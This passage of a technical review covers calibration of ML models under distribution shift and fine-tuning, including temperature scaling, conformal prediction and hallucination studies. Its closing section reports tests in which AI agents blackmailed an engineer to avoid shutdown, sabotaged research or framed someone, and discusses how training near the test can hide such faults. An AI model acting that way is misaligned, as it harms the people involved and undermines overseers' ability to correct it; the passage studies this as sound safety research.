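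One exception to the pattern is ProDA, a tuning method that gave an ECE of 1.6% on new ImageNet classes, slightly better than untuned CLIP's 2.1%. Temperature scaling fitted on the tuned classes then cut the ECE on those classes from 4.8% to 1.9%, but raised it to 3.9% on the new classes. Temperature scaling corrects underconfidence by making all the probabilities more extreme, which worsens calibration on classes where the model isn't underconfident.

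### Score margins

Sharifdeen, Shamshad and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Calibrating Prompt Tuning of Vision-Language Models*, explain both errors by the margin, which is the gap between the highest logit and the next one. According to their account, tuning makes margins too small on the tuned classes and too large on the new ones. This invented two-class example, where the logistic function σ turns each margin into a confidence, shows how the two errors can arise in one model:

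| Classes | Accuracy | Margin that would match it | Margin after tuning | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned | 88% | 2.0 | 1.4 | 80% |
| New | 70% | 0.85 | 2.0 | 88% |

Because CLIP multiplies each cosine by 100, a margin of 2 is a difference of 0.02 between two cosines. Small changes in the text vectors can therefore greatly change the confidence.

The account partly restates what it is meant to explain, since confidence is calculated from the logits and a wider margin nearly always means higher confidence. It doesn't explain why tuning changes the margins in opposite directions. In one of the team's training experiments, they rewarded the model only for wide margins, and its ECE on new classes could rise because wider margins also raise confidence in wrong answers. When they also kept the average and spread of the text vectors close to those of the original CLIP, fewer errors had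 high confidence. This suggests that tuning causes the overconfidence by displacing the text vectors, which fits the link with distance that Wang and colleagues found.

The underconfidence on tuned classes is compatible with the T5 results if the tuned models stayed in the early stage that Chen and colleagues described, where accuracy can rise faster than confidence. They may have stayed there because prompt tuning adjusts very few numbers and Sharifdeen and colleagues used only 16 pictures per class.

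### Ranking answers in generated text

Unlike a classifier, which gives one probability per class, a model that writes text gives a probability for every token. Developers can combine these probabilities into a confidence score in many ways, or sample several answers and check how well they agree. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) tested 12 such scores on six language models, the largest with 14 billion parameters. The researchers fine-tuned each model separately on English–Afrikaans translation, questions about a text, and school mathematics, giving 216 combinations of score, task and model. By their measure, calibration got worse after fine-tuning in 112 combinations (statistically significantly in 43) and better in 104 (significantly in 47). They concluded that the direction of the change can't be predicted from the model before fine-tuning.

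Their measure, the prediction-rejection ratio (PRR), is about ranking. It discards answers one by one, starting with the least confident, and tracks the average quality of those that remain. The area under this curve gives

PRR = (area for the score − area for a random order) / (area for a perfect order − area for a random order).

If the three areas are 0.75 for the score, 0.60 for a random order and 0.90 for a perfect one, the PRR is (0.75 − 0.60)/(0.90 − 0.60) = 0.5. A negative PRR means the score ranks answers worse than chance. Like the AUROC, the PRR depends only on the order of the scores, so the study doesn't show whether fine-tuning made the models overconfident.

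The nearly even split is also partly an artefact. Some of the 12 scores, such as entropy, go up when the model is less confident, and the researchers didn't reverse them. For BART on questions about a text, fine-tuning raised the PRR of average token probability by 0.63 and lowered the PRR of entropy by 0.64. Both changes reflect the same improvement in ranking, but the researchers counted the second as a decline. For average token probability alone, the ranking improved in 13 of 18 combinations of model and task. It improved for all six models on questions about a text and for five on translation, but for only two on mathematics. Whether fine-tuning improves the ranking therefore seems to depend on the task more than the overall count suggests.

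Before fine-tuning, the models' output often wasn't an attempt at the task, so their confidence scores from that stage may not mean much as a baseline. Compared with the same models after one epoch (one pass through the training data), the final models did worse in 110 of the 216 combinations, but only two of those declines were significant.

Training choices still mattered. The PRR sometimes fell by as much as 0.29 from one epoch to the next, and the best score to use could change during training. The researchers also compared training sets of 100, 500, 1,000 and 2,000 examples. Set size made a significant difference in 31 combinations when they fixed the number of epochs, but larger sets then also meant more training steps. When they fixed the number of steps instead, set size made a significant difference in only 13 combinations.

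Fine-tuning can raise confidence without improving the answers. Between the first epoch and the end of training, Llama 3.1's average token probability rose without a matching rise in quality on 51% of the questions about a text, while the opposite happened on 12%. One likely reason is that fine-tuning makes wording similar to the training examples more probable, so a wrong answer can get a high probability if its wording is familiar.

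To test this, the researchers measured how similar each test question was to the closest training example. BART was somewhat more confident on the more similar questions when answering questions about a text (PRR of 0.10 to 0.21, where 0 means no link) and when doing mathematics (0.12 to 0.32). There was no clear link for translation, and Flan-T5, the other model they tested this way, showed none for mathematics. Similarity to the training data can therefore affect confidence, but explains only a small part of it.

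### Instruction tuning

Instruction tuning trains a pretrained model to follow requests. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) compared six base models with their instruction-tuned versions on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. They report that instruction tuning raised mean accuracy from 68.1% to 71.8%, but also roughly tripled mean expected calibration error (ECE), from 6.2% to 19.3%.

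| Model | ECE, base | ECE, instruction-tuned | ECE, instruction-tuned, in chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.6% | 11.8% | 16.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5.7% | 8.0% | 10.9% |
| Qwen3 4B | 4.3% | 24.0% | 24.2% |
| Qwen3 30B | 4.0% | 11.3% | 13.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6.2% | 38.4% | 42.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 10.3% | 22.3% | 24.5% |

This ECE covers the probabilities of all four options, not just the chosen one. In each family, calibration worsened less in the larger model. Putting the question in chat format added 2.7 points on average, perhaps because the models are overconfident in their own answers. The models rated an answer 16 to 27 points more likely to be right, depending on how the team asked, when it appeared as their own than when the same answer came from the user.

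These results make it harder to blame narrowness for the damage, because instruction data usually covers many subjects and kinds of request, and MMLU is not an especially unfamiliar test for these models. The training method may matter more. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite research finding that reward models, which score a model's responses during later training, often give higher scores to confident responses, whether or not they are right. To find out how much narrowness adds, researchers would have to fine-tune copies of one model on narrow and broad datasets of the same size, using the same method, and compare their calibration.

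### Traces of the pretraining data

In *The Magic Correlations*, Fan, Paparas and colleagues (2026) tested whether the choice of pretraining data still matters after fine-tuning. They pretrained models with 240 million and 1 billion parameters on nine mixtures of web pages, code and reference material, then fine-tuned every model on the same instruction dataset. For each of 20 benchmarks, they calculated how strongly the models' results before fine-tuning correlated with their results afterwards.

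| Average correlation, before and after | 240 million parameters | 1 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.68 | 0.39 |
| Accuracy | 0.51 | 0.60 |

In the smaller models, a pretraining mixture that led to high confidence before fine-tuning usually still did afterwards. This was much less true in the larger models, although accuracy carried over slightly better. A developer who used small models to choose pretraining data could therefore misjudge how confident a larger model would be after fine-tuning.

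The effect of pretraining on FineWeb-Edu, a narrower set of web pages filtered for educational value, also changed with model size. Compared with a more general web collection, FineWeb-Edu raised accuracy on sentence-pair tasks such as MNLI by 5.0 points in the small models but lowered it by 4.4 points in the larger ones. Fan and colleagues also checked whether models were more confident on the benchmarks where they were more accurate. On the sentence-pair tasks, the filtered pages lowered this correlation from 0.68 to −0.12 in the small models but raised it by 0.16 in the larger ones.

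These figures are rough because each correlation between the two stages comes from only nine mixtures, and there were only four sentence-pair benchmarks. The study used one fine-tuning dataset, so it can't show whether a narrower one would erase more of the pretraining's influence. A high correlation also doesn't mean good calibration, since a model could be overconfident by the same amount before and after fine-tuning.

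### Teaching a model new facts

Fine-tuning data often contains facts that the model didn't learn in pretraining. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested how training on such facts affects a model's existing knowledge. They asked a version of Google's PaLM 2 short factual questions, such as where a place is or who founded a company, using ten prompts and sampling many answers per prompt. They classed a fact as unknown if the model never got it right. Then they fine-tuned the model on equally sized training sets of different kinds of fact, and tested it on other facts.

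The model learned new facts much more slowly than it learned to repeat facts it already knew. Training did little harm if it stopped after 5 to 10 epochs, when accuracy on separate validation questions was highest, because the model had learned few of the new facts by then. After 50 epochs, it had learned all of them and the harm was severe.

| Facts in the training set | Test accuracy, early stop | Test accuracy, 50 epochs | Accuracy on well-known facts, early stop | Accuracy on well-known facts, 50 epochs |
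|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answered correctly before | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.7% | 98.4% |
| Answered correctly with some prompts | 43.6% | 43.2% | 98.4% | 97.5% |
| Unknown | 37.5% | 25.8% | 95.6% | 55.8% |

Training the model on facts it knew less firmly, rather than on the most familiar ones, made it better at answering questions about other less firmly known facts. It remained almost as accurate on well-known facts.

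Gekhman and colleagues fitted a simple formula to results from training sets with different proportions of unknown facts:

test accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3K − 8.3U,

where K and U are the shares of the whole training set made up of known and unknown examples that the model has learned so far. If half the examples are unknown, learning all of them should cost 8.3 × 0.5, or about 4.2 points. The measured accuracy for such a set fell from 43.0% at the early stop to 38.8% after 50 epochs, which is also a drop of 4.2 points. A smaller drop occurred on types of question that weren't in the training data at all. The team thought the model was learning a general habit of giving answers that its knowledge doesn't support.

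The study used only one model, but Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, repeated the main experiment with two sizes of Qwen 2.5 and with Llama 3.1. They trained on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts and tested on well-known facts held out of training. In the smallest model, accuracy on the held-out facts rose to 93%, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the unknown facts. When the team left out the unknown facts, accuracy stayed at about 96%, so fine-tuning on a narrow question-and-answer task did not by itself make the model less accurate on these facts.

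Kaplan and colleagues conclude instead that new facts mainly interfere with old facts about similar names, because the model represents them in overlapping ways. They taught models invented facts about either realistic names, such as "Bergadena" for a city, or random strings of characters. The realistic names caused forgetting that grew quickly with the number of facts. For example, a model that had learned that Bergadena is in Greece made mistakes about real cities such as Milan. The random strings caused almost no forgetting, even with a million new facts. If the models had been learning a habit of unsupported answers, both kinds of names should have done similar damage.

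Ordinary instruction data produced a milder version of the effect. After fine-tuning on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, the model's accuracy on well-known facts was 7.4 points below the highest level in any of the study's runs, but only 2.6 points below its level before fine-tuning. The damage therefore depends less on how narrow a dataset is than on how many new facts it teaches and how closely they resemble facts the model already knows.

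These experiments measured wrong answers but not the probabilities the models assigned to them. A separate study, *How do language models learn facts?* (2025), found that models became overconfident in wrong predictions as they learned facts about the people in their training data. Fine-tuning on new people quickly reduced the models' knowledge of the earlier ones, and mixing old facts into the new data only partly prevented this.

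### Answers to unfamiliar questions

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, propose that a model responds to unfamiliar questions with the kind of answer that went with unfamiliar questions in its fine-tuning data. Forgetting can't explain these responses, because the model never knew the correct answers. During fine-tuning, the model has no useful knowledge about the unfamiliar questions, but it can still lower its loss by learning which answers they tend to have. The resulting blind guess is like the optimal constant solution in Kang's earlier work on networks without pretraining, except that it depends only on the examples the pretrained model doesn't know, not on the whole training set. With ordinary supervised fine-tuning, the guess gives each answer a probability equal to its frequency among those examples.

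The team tested this by fine-tuning Llama 2 on two versions of MMLU. In one, the correct answers to unfamiliar questions were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. In the other, half were B and half were C. The answers to familiar questions were spread evenly in both versions. As the test questions became less familiar, the first model's predictions moved towards 25% for each letter, and the second model's moved towards 50% each for B and C.

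Suppose the correct answers to unfamiliar test questions are spread evenly over the four letters, and both models rely entirely on their blind guesses. Each is right 25% of the time. The first model is calibrated because its confidence is also 25%, but the second has a confidence of 50% and is overconfident by 25 percentage points. The models differ only in the answers to the unfamiliar fine-tuning questions, so a developer who checked the balance of answers among familiar questions would find nothing wrong.

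A model can also learn to fall back on "I don't know". Kang and colleagues fine-tuned a model on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, after changing the answers to unfamiliar training questions to "I don't know". The model then said this more often as test questions became less familiar. When they instead gave the same number of "I don't know" labels to random training questions, the model said it about equally often for familiar and unfamiliar questions. The labels therefore had to be attached to questions the model couldn't answer for it to learn when to say "I don't know".

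Rewards had a similar effect in reinforcement learning, where the model tries out answers and receives a score for each. A right answer scored 2 points and a wrong one scored −3. When "I don't know" also scored −3, the model guessed on unfamiliar questions, since a wrong answer scored no worse. When "I don't know" scored 0, the model increasingly declined to answer. With those scores, an answer with probability p of being right earns 2p − 3(1 − p) on average, which is above zero only if p is more than 0.6.

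Gekhman and colleagues got a compatible result with a different model and dataset. In a training set where half the facts were unknown to the model, they replaced the answers to the unknown ones with "I don't know". At the early stop, the resulting model answered 59% of the test questions and got 62% of those right, while a model trained on the original answers attempted every question and got 43% right. The model trained to say "I don't know" therefore got fewer questions right overall, about 36%, but its accuracy on the questions it answered was still 62% after 50 epochs, when the other model's had fallen to 39%.

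## Ways to correct or prevent misplaced confidence

Teaching a model to answer "I don't know" changes its answers, but developers can also correct only its probabilities, most often with temperature scaling. This correction depends on the labelled cases used to fit it, which usually come from the same narrow population as the training data.

### One temperature for two hospitals

Suppose a two-class model has a gap of 4 between its logits on every scan, which gives a confidence of 98%, but it is right only 88% of the time at its home hospital. Temperature scaling on that hospital's validation set finds T = 2, which halves the gap and lowers the confidence to 88%. At another hospital, the model produces the same scores but is right only 70% of the time, so with T = 2 it is overconfident by 18 percentage points. Calibrating it there would require a T of about 4.7, which can't be determined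 from the home validation set and would make the model underconfident by 18 points at home.

Scaling still helped in this case, because without it the model would have been overconfident by 28 points. It can do harm if the model starts out underconfident. T is then below 1, which raises the model's confidence and removes the underconfidence that would have offset some of the overconfidence elsewhere.

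Hekler and colleagues saw this with the recent, underconfident image classifiers they tested. On ordinary ImageNet pictures, temperature scaling cut ConvNeXt's ECE from 0.094 to 0.016. The benefit shrank as the pictures became more distorted. For EVA, scaling raised the ECE by 0.018 at the fourth of five distortion levels and by 0.034 at the fifth. The three more elaborate correction methods they tried also worsened EVA's calibration at those levels. ResNet and the older vision transformer improved more consistently, even on the two sets of real shifted photographs.

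More flexible corrections don't solve the problem. On ordinary pictures, methods that fit a curve from confidence to accuracy beat temperature scaling for all six models. Their lead narrowed as the distortion grew, and temperature scaling did better for the older vision transformer at the strongest distortion level. Temperature scaling was also one of the two most reliable methods on the four medical datasets.

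### Adding unrelated pictures

Roschewitz and colleagues made these corrections work better on shifted data by adding pictures of textures to the validation set, about one for every ten pictures already there. The textures had nothing to do with the task, so each label gave every class the same probability. For single models trained from scratch, corrections fitted this way gave the best calibration on shifted data in all eight tasks, including mammography. Temperature scaling with added textures did at least as well as a newer method designed for shifts.

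The two-hospital example shows why this works. Suppose the model's logit gap is also 4 on the textures, and there is one texture for every ten scans. The model's chosen class is correct for 88% of the scans and is assigned a probability of 50% in each texture's label, so its average label probability is (10 × 0.88 + 0.5)/11, or 84.5%. The fitted T rises from 2 to about 2.35, which lowers the model's confidence to 84.5%. Its overconfidence at the second hospital falls from 18 points to 14.5, but it becomes underconfident by 3.5 points at its home hospital.

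Roschewitz and colleagues saw the same trade-off on several tasks, including chest X-rays and diabetic eye disease. The textures improved calibration on shifted data but worsened it on familiar data, sometimes substantially. The best number of textures also varied between tasks. The developer chooses how much the method lowers the model's confidence, but the textures hold no information about how large the next shift will be.

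Developers can build in some of this caution during training. Label smoothing replaces the target probability of 1 with a slightly lower one, such as 0.975 for two classes, and entropy regularisation rewards less certain predictions. Together they gave the lowest ECE of any training method in seven of the eight tasks when the team did not correct the probabilities afterwards. When it did, the choice of training method made no consistent difference.

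### Averaging several models

Roschewitz and colleagues found that averages of three models were better calibrated on shifted data than single models, whichever correction they used. Calibrating each model before averaging gave better calibration on shifted data, while averaging first and then calibrating the result was usually better on familiar data.

A likely reason is that averaging lowers confidence where the models disagree. If three models each give 88% to the same class, the average is 88%. If one of them instead gives 88% to the other class, the average for the class the other two favor drops to 63%. Disagreement tends to be more common on unfamiliar inputs, where lower confidence is most useful. On familiar inputs, disagreement can make the average underconfident, and a temperature fitted after averaging then raises confidence on all inputs.

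Adding textures to the validation set often made the averaged models worse on both kinds of data, perhaps because their confidence was already low enough. The best results overall came from fine-tuning broadly pretrained models, calibrating each with ordinary temperature scaling, and then averaging them.

### Using several sources to set the temperature

A developer with labelled cases from both hospitals could fit one temperature to the combined set. If each hospital contributes the same number of scans, overall accuracy is 79% and the fitted temperature is about 3. The model looks perfectly calibrated on the combined set, but it is underconfident by 9 percentage points at one hospital and overconfident by 9 at the other.

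Multi-domain temperature scaling gives each case its own temperature. In *Robust Calibration with Multi-domain Temperature Scaling*, Yu, Bates and colleagues (2022) first fit a separate temperature for each source. They then fit a linear regression that uses the network's internal features for each case to predict the temperature of the source it came from. For a new case, the regression predicts a temperature from the features alone, so nobody needs to know which source it came from.

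They fitted the correction to microscope pictures of cells from four experiments and tested it on pictures from 14 others. The table gives the average ECE on the 14 unseen experiments for three networks.

| Network | No correction | One temperature | Multi-domain scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 26.2% | 13.8% | 5.3% |
| ResNeXt-50 | 20.7% | 11.8% | 5.1% |
| DenseNet-121 | 24.5% | 13.1% | 5.4% |

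These are large gains from only four extra sources, and they didn't require retraining the networks. The gains were much smaller elsewhere. For a vision transformer on distorted ImageNet pictures, a single temperature gave an ECE of 4.0% on unseen distortions and multi-domain scaling gave 3.9%.

The method relies on the new source resembling at least one of the old ones. If blurred scans needed a high temperature at the hospitals used for fitting, the regression can assign a high temperature to blurred scans from a new hospital. The regression has no basis for a correction if the new hospital's scans differ in a way that none of the earlier scans did.

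### Prediction intervals

Some models report a range instead of a probability, such as a hospital stay of three to nine days. Conformal prediction sets the width of the range so that the range contains the right answer at a chosen rate, called the coverage. In a simple version with a target of 90%, the developer measures the size of the model's error on each of 99 patients kept out of training. The 90th smallest error becomes the margin on either side of every new prediction. If a new patient comes from the same population, that patient's error is equally likely to have any rank among the 100 errors, so it falls within the margin at least 90% of the time. This holds even for a poor model, though its ranges will be wide.

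After a shift, the ranks are no longer equally likely, so coverage can fall below its target. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues showed this in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019), using noise measurements from aircraft wing sections. The target was 90%, and average coverage was 90.2% on familiar data but 82.2% after they changed the mix of test cases.

Their remedy gives more influence to the calibration cases that are more typical of the new population. The weight of a case with inputs x is the density ratio

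w(x) = (density of x in the new population) / (density of x in the calibration population).

For a new case, the margin m is the smallest error size for which

(total weight of calibration cases with errors up to m) / (total weight of all calibration cases + weight of the new case) ≥ 0.9.

With the true weights, coverage returned to 90.8%. In practice, developers have to estimate the weights, which they can do by training a classifier to tell new inputs from calibration inputs and using its odds that an input is new as the weight. This method needs many inputs from the new population, but they don't have to be labeled. In this experiment, estimated weights gave coverage of 91.0%.

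The guarantee holds only if the relation between inputs and answers stays the same, so the method doesn't handle concept shift. The weights must also be exact or, as *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) puts it, well approximated. Finally, every kind of input in the new population must occur in the calibration population, and narrow data is most likely to break this condition.

Suppose 90 of 100 calibration patients are under 65 and 10 are older, while at a new hospital the proportions are reversed. Each younger patient gets a weight of 0.1/0.9, or 0.11, and each older one gets 0.9/0.1, or 9. A common formula for the effective sample size is

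(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights),

which comes to about 12 here. The 100 patients are worth only about as much as 12 from the new hospital, so the margin depends heavily on the errors for a few older people.

With a target of 95%, the method can't give an older patient a finite range. The new patient's own weight is 9 out of a total of 109, or 8.3%, which leaves only 91.7% for the calibration patients. The method can still give a younger patient a finite range. If the home hospital had treated nobody over 65, the density ratio for older patients would be infinite, and no amount of data from younger patients would help.

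Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026), in *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, tested 12 methods for producing ranges meant to contain the true value 95% of the time, using seven engineering datasets. The harder tests included training on concrete up to 28 days old and testing on older concrete, and training on a power plant's cooler hours and testing on its hottest ones. On familiar data, the conformal methods' ranges contained the true value in at least 94.6% of cases on every dataset. In the harder tests, the 11 methods that always give a finite range averaged between 40% and 75%.

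The twelfth method, which used density-ratio weights, gave no finite range for 85% of cases. When it did give one, the range still contained the true value about 95% of the time. On the five datasets where the test inputs lay entirely outside the training range, it gave no finite range for 98% of cases. This is reasonable, since the calibration data contain no cases like the new ones. The few finite ranges it gave could still be wrong, and on the concrete data only 67% of them contained the true strength.

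The other two hard shifts were a new kind of engine fault and an air-quality sensor's first winter. In both, the inputs looked much like those in the training data, but their relation to the right answer had changed. A classifier that compares inputs finds little difference in such cases, so the weighted method can return ranges that look ordinary but carry no guarantee. Some methods based on Gaussian processes, which become less certain far from their training data, reached full coverage only with ranges twice as wide as the whole spread of possible answers, which is too wide to be useful.

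Wang and Goel (2026), in *Weight Clipping for Robust Conformal Inference under Unbounded Covariate Shifts*, cap the weights while estimating them, so that a handful of cases with extreme weights can't determine the margin. The cap lowers coverage by an amount they can estimate, and they make up for it by aiming somewhat above 90%. This works if only a small part of the new population is rare in the calibration data. In the example with older patients, a cap of 5 would remove 40% of the total weight, far more than a higher target could make up for.

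Estimates of how often a prediction set leaves out the right label can fail in the same way. *Backward Conformal Prediction under Covariate Shift* (2026) describes a method that fixes the number of labels in each set and estimates this error rate. When the calibration and test images barely overlapped, the estimates were 21% to 87% too low.

### Limiting the damage during fine-tuning

Stopping early is the easiest way to keep fine-tuning from raising confidence too far. In *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs. Validation ECE was lowest at epoch 60, and accuracy improved only a little after that. They saw the same pattern when they fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on school science questions. Choosing when to stop with a validation set that resembles the training data may still mean stopping too late for unfamiliar inputs, as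 it did in the MRI experiments on distributional overfitting.

Developers can also move a fine-tuned model part of the way back towards the original. WiSE-FT, a method published in 2022 for models such as CLIP, averages the two sets of weights:

new weights = (1 − a) × original weights + a × fine-tuned weights,

with a between 0 and 1. If only the last layer has changed, this also averages the logits. Suppose the original model has a gap of 1 between two logits on an unfamiliar input and the fine-tuned model has a gap of 5. With a = 0.5 the gap is 3, and the confidence is 95% instead of 99.3%. On shifted versions of ImageNet, WiSE-FT made fine-tuned models more accurate without making them less accurate on ImageNet itself. Those results are about accuracy, and a smaller logit gap improves calibration only if the fine-tuned model was overconfident.

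Mixing broad data into the fine-tuning set means that any change that makes the model worse on the general examples increases the training loss. In *How do language models learn facts?*, this only partly prevented forgetting. Researchers would have to measure confidence on subjects in neither dataset to find out whether the mixture also protects calibration.

Xie and colleagues developed a method that continues training but uses an early version of the model as a reference. They save the model at the epoch with the lowest validation ECE, then train with the loss

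cross-entropy + α × D(early, current) + β × D(prototype, current),

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. The early probabilities come from the saved model's answers. The prototype probabilities depend on how close an example lies to the average of each class in the saved model's internal features, so an example between two classes gets a less certain target.

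The first penalty stops the endless growth of scores that ordinary training allows. If α is 0.2 and β is zero, the loss on one example is lowest when the probability of the correct answer is

(1 + 0.2 × early probability) / 1.2.

The target is 93% for an example that the early model gave 60%, and 99.8% for one that it gave 99%. Ordinary cross-entropy pushes both towards 100%, so the method holds confidence down mainly on examples to which the early model gave lower probabilities.

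To test Llama 3 8B under distribution shift, the team fine-tuned it on ARC-Easy, a set of science questions, and then gave it other multiple-choice questions.

| Test questions | ECE, ordinary fine-tuning | ECE, early reference | Accuracy, ordinary fine-tuning | Accuracy, early reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (familiar) | 6.5% | 1.7% | 92.8% | 92.7% |
| ARC-Challenge (harder science) | 18.3% | 9.3% | 79.8% | 77.6% |
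| SciQ (other science) | 6.7% | 2.5% | 92.4% | 92.2% |
| CommonsenseQA | 25.4% | 12.5% | 72.1% | 73.1% |

The ECE fell by about three quarters on familiar questions but only by half on the harder science questions and on CommonsenseQA. An ECE of 12.5% is still large. On ARC-Challenge, the method also lowered accuracy by about two points. A rival method, IB-EDL, had an ECE of 11.1% there with no loss of accuracy, so a developer who cares about both calibration and accuracy might prefer it. When the team fine-tuned and tested on ARC-Challenge, the ECE was 3.6% with the early reference but 9.7% with a later, more accurate one.

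Reinforcement learning can reward calibration directly if the model states its confidence in words. In *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026), a reasoning model states its probability of being right once before it works on a problem and again after it answers. The second probability, p, earns a reward of 1 − (p − c)², where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the true chance of being right is 70%, the average reward is highest at p = 0.7, and exaggerating lowers it. The first probability is scored against the share of right answers over several attempts at the same problem. Of the methods compared, this one had the lowest expected calibration error (ECE) on GPQA and TriviaQA, two of the three unfamiliar question sets.

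### Testing on whole sources

None of these methods shows how wrong a model's confidence will be in a new place, so developers need labelled cases from sources not used in training or correction. A random split of the data can't provide them, because rows from the same source end up on both sides. For example, a model could learn from an engine's readings on Monday and be tested on the same engine's readings on Tuesday. Lawal and colleagues kept each engine's readings together for this reason, and recommend splitting calibration data by the unit on which the model will be used, such as an engine or a site.

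A reasonable test has these steps:

1. Group the data by hospital, scanner, year, writing team or whatever else is likely to change in use.
2. Train on some groups, choose the settings and temperature on others, and keep the rest for the final test. With few groups, rotate them so that each serves as the test once.
3. For each test group, report accuracy, mean confidence minus accuracy, and the Brier score.
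4. Repeat the whole process with several random seeds, and report the worst result as well as the average.

Developers should report the second figure in step 3 with its sign, because a positive gap calls for a higher temperature and a negative gap calls for a lower one. They should also report it separately for each group, because the errors of +9 and −9 points in the two-hospital example would average to zero. The Brier score reflects errors that cancel within a group, but it is best for comparing two models on the same group.

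Choosing settings requires separate groups of data because results on familiar data can be a poor guide. Lawal and colleagues tuned every method on familiar data only. The resulting improvements predicted improvements on familiar test data and under mild shifts, but had almost no relation to results under hard shifts (rank correlation 0.04). The random seed also matters because models that perform equally well on familiar data can differ greatly elsewhere, as the hundred BERT models did on sentences with subject and object swapped.

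The number of test groups limits what developers can conclude about a new group. Suppose a model's calibration error is at most 5 points at each of five test hospitals, and the next hospital is like a random draw from the same population. The chance that the next hospital has a larger error than all five is then 1 in 6, by the ranking argument behind conformal prediction. With 20 test hospitals, it is 1 in 21. Thousands more scans from the original five would make the error estimates for those hospitals more precise but would leave the 1 in 6 chance unchanged.

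This test can't detect a fault that all the groups share, such as sepsis labels based on billing codes or a habit of X-raying the sickest patients in bed. It also can't detect later changes, such as those Google made to its search engine, though holding out the most recent year gives some idea of how quickly a model goes out of date. Developers can find such failures only by continuing to collect and check labelled cases after release.

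## What this means for teaching aligned behaviour from small datasets

Developers also use small datasets to teach language models how to behave. They fine-tune a broadly trained model on examples of good conduct, such as refusing to help with a crime or admitting a mistake, and hope it will behave equally well in situations the examples don't cover. A model is aligned if it acts as its developers intend, and misaligned if it deceives people, harms them or works against its developers.

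Some of the findings about images and medical records also apply to alignment training. A model can do well on cases like its training examples and badly elsewhere, and several rules can fit the same examples equally well. An assistant that has learned "never deceive anyone" behaves the same in every chat as one that has learned "never deceive anyone in a chat", but the two may differ once they can send emails or run programs. The findings about calibration apply less well. Studies of alignment training count how often a model misbehaves and rarely measure the probabilities it assigns to its answers, so the overconfidence they reveal is mostly the developers' rather than the model's.

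If a model never misbehaves in 1,000 runs of a test, its developers can be fairly sure that its true rate of misbehaviour on that test is below 0.3%, because a model with a higher rate would get through all 1,000 runs without misbehaving less than 5% of the time. But they have learned very little about how the model behaves in situations unlike the test, just as testing a model on data from a single hospital shows little about how it would perform at others.

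### Training on situations close to the test

In 2025, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published tests that put AI agents in fictional ethical dilemmas. Models from several companies sometimes chose to blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's attempts to train this behaviour away. The researchers used three tests, which gave the model a chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of runs on average.

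They first tried training on situations close to the tests. Claude generated scenarios with the same structure, in which an assistant has a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it, and they fine-tuned the model on about 10,000 transcripts (30 million tokens). The assistant behaved well in every transcript, but the rate of misconduct fell only to 15%.

Next the team changed the responses. They gave Claude an extra instruction while it wrote the transcripts, telling it to think carefully about its role, be open about its uncertainty and leave final decisions to humans, then removed the instruction before training. The assistant still turned down the unethical option every time, but it more often discussed its ethics and values instead of ignoring the option. Training on the best version of these transcripts cut the rate to about 3%, and a larger set of about 85 million tokens cut it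 to about 1%.

A likely reason is that the original transcripts left the lesson unclear. If an assistant does its work and never mentions the chance to sabotage a rival, its behaviour fits both "don't sabotage" and "do the assigned task first". An explanation of why sabotage would be wrong rules out the second reading.

Low rates on these tests can still mislead, because training close to a test can remove the symptom that the test detects and leave the fault in place. The figures in this example are invented:

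| Model | Misconduct on the test | Misconduct in other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 22% | 11% |
| After training close to the test | 1% | 10% |
| After training that corrects the fault | 1% | 1% |

A developer who sees only the test results can't tell the last two models apart. Before training, the high rate on the test was a useful warning of problems outside it. Training on examples close to the test lowered that rate but fixed hardly any of those problems, so the test no longer gave a useful warning.

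Kutasov and colleagues similarly found that training on near-test scenarios lowered misconduct on the tests but not on a separate automated audit. Anthropic also trained a released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, on such scenarios, and its blackmail rate was then near zero. In situations far from its training data, however, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on those scenarios. The two released models differ in other ways too, so the audit of the experimental models is the better evidence.

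### Advice on other people's dilemmas

The best dataset was much less like the tests. In its conversations, a user asks the assistant for advice about a situation where they could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or avoiding oversight. The assistant faces no dilemma of its own and takes no action. Training on three million tokens of this advice reduced misconduct on the tests as much as training on about 85 million tokens of data that resembled the tests. The model trained on the advice also did best on an older version of Anthropic's automated audit.

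Another of the team's experiments suggests that the advice worked because of the quality of the responses, rather than because it was unlike the tests. To make the data, Claude drafted and revised each user's question, then wrote a response and rewrote it to match the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's document on how Claude should act and why. When the team skipped revising the questions, the rate of misconduct was 2%, about the same as with the full process, but it was 19% without the rewriting of the responses, hardly better than with no training on advice.

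So a small set of ordinary advice would probably have achieved little. The near-test data reached 3% without such rewriting, but that dataset was ten times larger. The advantage of the advice data was that its lesson carried over to agents with their own goals and tools, once its responses were good enough.

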